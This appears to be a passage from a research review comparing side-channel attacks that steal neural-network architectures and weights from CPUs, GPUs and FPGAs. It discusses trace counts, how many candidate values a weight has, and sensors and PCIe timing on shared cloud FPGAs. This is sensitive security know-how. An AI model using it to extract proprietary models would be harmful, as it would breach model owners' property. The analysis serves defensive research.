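| FPGA | MERCURY | Circuit on the same FPGA | Supply voltage | Layer types, some settings | 16 layers | Shared FPGA, profiled sensor position |
| FPGA | Moini and colleagues | Circuit on the same FPGA | Supply voltage | Outlines of input images | Digit classifier | Shared FPGA, repeated image |

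Attacks on CPUs and GPUs have recovered more of a model's architecture than attacks on FPGAs. The closest thing to a common test is ResNet-18, although the attackers used different methods. At its best, DeepCache recovered every operation and setting on a CPU, and DeepSniffer got only some sizes and a few layers wrong on a GPU. On an FPGA, Tian and colleagues could tell ResNet-18 from MobileNet but didn't reconstruct its architecture.

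Hermes copied whole networks from GPUs, including their weights, but only because the weights crossed the PCIe link unencrypted. Among attacks that infer weights from power or emissions, Batina and colleagues copied small networks from microcontrollers, while attacks on GPUs have recovered the weights of two layers at most. FPGA results are also small. Méndez Real and Salvador (2021), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks*, report that Yoshida's group needed 100,000 power traces to recover nine 8-bit weights. They also explain that DeepEM used emissions only to find the architecture. It then trained copies on the victim model's outputs, and these lost between 1.1% and 26.2% in accuracy.

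### Were FPGAs much less explored?

Horváth and colleagues survey 27 physical attacks and label 13 of them as attacks on FPGAs, eight on CPUs (including microcontrollers) and six on GPUs. They list an attack by Maji and colleagues under FPGAs, but Méndez Real and Salvador confirm that it used three microcontrollers. Correcting this label gives 12 attacks on FPGAs, nine on CPUs and six on GPUs.

| Physical attacks | FPGA | CPU | GPU |
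|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Dated 2020 or earlier | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| On architecture alone | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| On weights | 7 | 3 | 1 |

The claim common in 2021 was wrong for physical attacks, because researchers had studied FPGAs as often as CPUs and more often than GPUs. The only GPU attack from 2020 or earlier is DeepSniffer, which the survey also cites as an attack that reads buses, a type it otherwise leaves out. Most of the attacks on weights also target FPGAs.

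The claim fits remote attacks much better. By the end of 2020, researchers had published at least four cache attacks on CPUs, as well as *Rendered Insecure* and Leaky DNN on GPUs. In their July 2021 survey of microcontrollers and FPGAs, Méndez Real and Salvador found only one group, Moini's, that had attacked a neural network on an FPGA remotely. Tian and colleagues were working on remote attacks, so their claim was fair if they meant only remote ones. MERCURY and later work on hardware settings and colour photographs have since narrowed the gap.

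Researchers had also neglected commercial accelerators. Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay note in *AI Attacks AI* that most earlier attacks targeted either simple embedded devices or FPGA accelerators that researchers had designed themselves. Counting papers doesn't show this gap, because an attack on nine weights in a laboratory circuit counts as much as an attack on a commercial product.

### Building a sensor or using what the machine exposes

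An FPGA tenant can measure power much more often than a CPU tenant. Tian and colleagues' voltage sensor took 24 million readings a second, while DeepTheft took 1,000 a second from an Intel energy counter. Operators can hide an energy counter with a software update, as Docker did, but they can't remove the carry chains used in the voltage sensor, because every ordinary adder on an FPGA needs them.

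DeepTheft recovered far more of each architecture than MERCURY did, even though it took 24,000 times fewer readings a second. Training data probably explains part of the difference, since DeepTheft learned from 10,000 architectures and MERCURY from 160. Better sensors help only if the attacker can interpret the signal. Attackers who share a CPU or GPU with the victim can also use shared caches, which can reveal which code or data the victim used, whereas a voltage sensor on an FPGA shows only how much current the neighbouring circuits draw.

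An FPGA tenant can also spy without a voltage sensor. *Gotcha! I Know What You are Doing on the FPGA Cloud* (Fang, Miao and colleagues, 2023) describes a circuit that repeatedly writes to the host computer's memory over PCIe and measures the transfer speed. Other circuits on the same FPGA share that link, so their transfers change the speed. A trained classifier identified the neighbouring circuit about 90% of the time when it came from a known list, and about 80% when the test included unknown circuits. The attacker's circuit makes only ordinary transfers, so a scanner that looks for voltage sensors would miss it.

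This attack identifies the circuit but not the network running on it. That is still useful because, as Fang and colleagues point out, other attacks on cloud FPGAs assume the attacker already knows what the victim's circuit does. The test was fairly easy because the victim's circuit ran constantly. Programs that use GPUs can also detect each other through PCIe delays, so this channel isn't unique to FPGAs.

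### Who shares the hardware

Attacks by co-located programs are more realistic on CPUs and GPUs than on FPGAs because commercial platforms share CPUs and GPUs more often. Mohammadi and colleagues describe this sharing as typical of platforms like Amazon's and Microsoft's. The last three attacks in the first table need shared FPGAs, which Amazon doesn't offer.

The difference is smaller for the most valuable models, which fill whole GPUs anyway. It also doesn't matter to an attacker with a probe or an antenna. For devices such as cameras and medical scanners, physical access matters more than cloud policy, whichever chip they use.

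A customer with a whole FPGA may still share the server with other customers. Fang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on Amazon's machines in which FPGAs in the same server slowed each other down when they accessed memory at the same time. The experimenters used the slowdown to work out how the FPGAs were arranged, not what they were running. Fang's classifier relies on a similar signal, so an attacker on a neighbouring FPGA might be able to identify a victim's circuit, but Fang and colleagues tested only circuits on the same chip.

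### How many guesses a weight takes

FPGA accelerators often use weights with very few bits. BarraCUDA, by Horvath and colleagues, lists six earlier attacks on weights in FPGAs, and every victim used single-bit or 8-bit weights. A single-bit weight has 2 possible values, an 8-bit weight has 256, and a 16-bit floating-point weight has up to 65,536, or 35,330 if the attacker considers only values between −5 and 5.

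However, the number of guesses also depends on how many unknown weights the chip combines before it stores a result. If each weight has b bits and the chip combines k of them, the attacker has to consider

candidates = 2^(b·k)

Dubey's FPGA circuit adds its products in a tree. Each register in the first stage holds the sum of two products, and the number of products per register doubles at each later stage, so Dubey and colleagues attacked only the first two stages.

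| Stored result | Bits per weight | Weights combined | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubey's FPGA tree, second stage | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| The same tree, fifth stage | 1 | 32 | 4.3 billion |
| Yoshida's FPGA array, one step | 8 | 1 | 256 |
| Jetson Nano GPU | 16 | 1 | 65,536 |
| Jetson Orin Nano GPU, deeper layers | 8 | 4 | 4.3 billion |
| Tensor Core, largest sum in Kraken's analysis | 8 | 16 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

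A GPU with 16-bit weights can be easier to attack than one with 8-bit weights. An attacker can reduce the number of candidate weights by making the other inputs zero, but this is difficult in deeper layers. BarraCUDA suggests recording traces with random inputs and keeping only those in which the unwanted inputs happen to be zero. ReLU helps by producing many zeros. If each input is zero half the time, independently of the others, three chosen inputs are all zero in one trace out of eight, so the attacker would need 2.4 million traces to get 300,000 usable ones.

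Having fewer candidates reduces the computing needed to test guesses, but has much less effect on the number of traces. Suppose the correct guess has a correlation of ρ with the signal and the N wrong guesses are unrelated to it. The correct guess starts to stand out after roughly

T = 2·ln(N)/ρ²

traces. Increasing N from 256 to 35,330 multiplies the number of guesses by 138 but doesn't quite double T. In practice, wrong guesses often predict nearly the same signal as the right one, so the attacker needs more traces than this formula suggests.

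Batina and colleagues used about 1,000 traces per experiment to recover the first 16 bits of each 32-bit weight from an 8-bit microcontroller. Dubey and colleagues needed 45,000 traces to recover single-bit weights from an FPGA. The signal was evidently much clearer on the microcontroller, which does one multiplication at a time.

The computing time doesn't closely follow the number of candidates either. BarraCUDA took six minutes to find a 16-bit weight and five to find an 8-bit one, even though the 8-bit attack had 138 times fewer candidates. Testing candidates therefore can't have taken most of that time. *Guess My Weight* (2026) presents a profiling attack that recovers a full 32-bit weight from power measurements, so even four billion possible values don't rule out an attack on a single weight.

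Weights stored in fewer bits are easier to recover exactly. Horváth and colleagues report that the best attack on single-bit networks recovered every weight correctly, whereas attacks on weights with more bits often leave small errors that affect later layers.

This difference between platforms is also shrinking, because GPUs increasingly use low-precision numbers too. In Kraken, Horvath and colleagues give 4 to 16 bits as the typical range for inference, and add that converting weights to integers gives the attacker a hint. Software usually scales each block of weights so that the largest one takes an extreme value, so an attacker who knows the block size knows before measuring anything that every block contains such a weight.

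### Standard software and custom circuits

Many GPU owners run the same few libraries, so what an attacker learns about one library can be used against many victims. FPGA circuits vary more. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* notes that a single network can run on many circuits with different amounts of parallelism, and that its attack works better when the attacker knows which circuit the victim uses. Méndez Real and Salvador point out that earlier attacks also depend on particular circuit designs: Yoshida's on a grid of multipliers, Dubey's on a tree of adders, and the image attacks by Wei's and Moini's groups on a buffer that feeds in rows of pixels.

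However, GPU software is less uniform than this suggests. In BarraCUDA, Horvath and colleagues explain that TensorRT times several versions of a layer's code and chooses the fastest. The order of the additions can therefore change with the layer's size or the GPU model, so the attacker has to examine each layer on a matching device. ModelSpy also became much less accurate when the victim used a different framework or a GPU from another generation.

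FPGA users can load a ready-made accelerator such as the DPU, NVDLA or VTA instead of designing their own circuit, so an attacker can study one design to prepare for many victims. An attacker who has profiled the DPU may know more about the next victim than one who has studied a GPU library that the victim has since updated. Custom circuits protect their owners mainly by making the attacker repeat the preparatory work, and Lomet and colleagues have shown that a sensor can help with that work.

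### Whether parallel hardware hides the signal

A chip that does many calculations at once mixes their signals, which should make each one harder to detect. Gupta and colleagues tested this on NVDLA, running on an FPGA with Linux active in the background. The version they used applies up to eight filters at once and overlaps successive operations. Their trained classifiers still recovered settings of LeNet, a small image network, with more than 95% accuracy. This suggests parallelism doesn't hide an architecture well, though LeNet is much simpler than the networks in most of the GPU attacks.

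Weights are harder to extract, and the effect of parallelism depends on what the parallel units share. In NVDLA, the eight units multiply the same input by weights from eight different filters, so when the attacker guesses one weight, the other seven results act as noise. In Kraken's attack, a Tensor Core applies one weight to 16 different inputs, so the attacker can predict all 16 results from a single guess.

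Suppose each result adds an amount v to the variation in the signal and everything else on the chip adds n. A prediction for one result has a correlation of √(v/(16v + n)) with the signal, while a prediction for all 16 has a correlation of √(16v/(16v + n)). The second correlation is four times as high, so the attacker needs about one sixteenth as many traces. In this ideal case, parallelism doesn't make the attack harder as long as the calculations share a weight. Real gains will be smaller if the 16 results don't reach their registers at exactly the same time.

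Running more work on the chip doesn't necessarily add much noise. When Horvath and colleagues increased the batch size from 1 to 16 in BarraCUDA, the number of threads rose from 512 to 7,232. An attack that had needed 300,000 traces on average still succeeded with 500,000. The GPU could run only a limited number of threads at once, so most of the extra ones had to wait.

Unsteady timing causes more trouble on GPUs than on FPGAs, and it forced the BarraCUDA researchers to align their traces. Horvath and colleagues describe FPGAs and microcontrollers as deterministic and sequential. "Deterministic" reasonably describes many FPGA circuits, but "sequential" doesn't fit NVDLA.

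Differences in clock speed make the platforms hard to compare directly. In BarraCUDA's list of earlier work, three of the four FPGA victims with a known clock speed ran at 24 or 25 MHz, and the fourth, the DPU, ran at 320 MHz. The two GPUs in BarraCUDA ran at 625 and 920 MHz. A slower clock lets the attacker take more readings of each operation, so the FPGA results may be due as much to slow clocks as to the type of chip.

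### Carrying an attack to another chip

No attack in the first table ran the same network on a CPU, a GPU and an FPGA, so the evidence that results carry over between platforms is mostly indirect. Correlation analysis has worked on all three, but each time the attacker had to find out what the chip stores and when. In BarraCUDA, Horvath and colleagues expect their method to work elsewhere after the same kind of preparation. In Kraken, they say that combining several readings of one weight would work on any platform. They tested this only on a GPU, but it should suit NVDLA, which keeps each weight in place for several clock cycles while the inputs change.

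Most studies that use several devices test only one kind of chip. Maji and colleagues attacked three microcontrollers by timing individual operations. They recovered floating-point weights with errors below 1%, and fixed-point and single-bit weights exactly. Méndez Real and Salvador doubt that this method would work on accelerators that carry out many operations at once. BarraCUDA covers two generations of GPU, but the number format changed along with the chip, so the results don't isolate the effect of the hardware.

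Attacks that use memory traffic can be compared more closely across GPUs and FPGAs. DeepSniffer took an idea that Hua and colleagues had used on an FPGA accelerator and adapted it to GPUs. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023) used reads and writes to an FPGA accelerator's buffer to narrow down the possible structures of networks such as AlexNet and VGG-16. Its attack recorded this traffic with hidden circuits added to the accelerator, which the paper compares to the use of performance counters in GPU studies. Memory traffic can reveal information about a network's structure on both platforms, but neither experiment shows how well an attacker could record the traffic on a finished product.

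Gupta and colleagues say their attack is portable to other hardware neural networks, but they tested it only on the FPGA version of NVDLA. NVIDIA also builds NVDLA into its Jetson Xavier computers as a fixed circuit. Running the attack on both would change the chip but not the accelerator's design, which is impossible when comparing a GPU library with a custom FPGA circuit.
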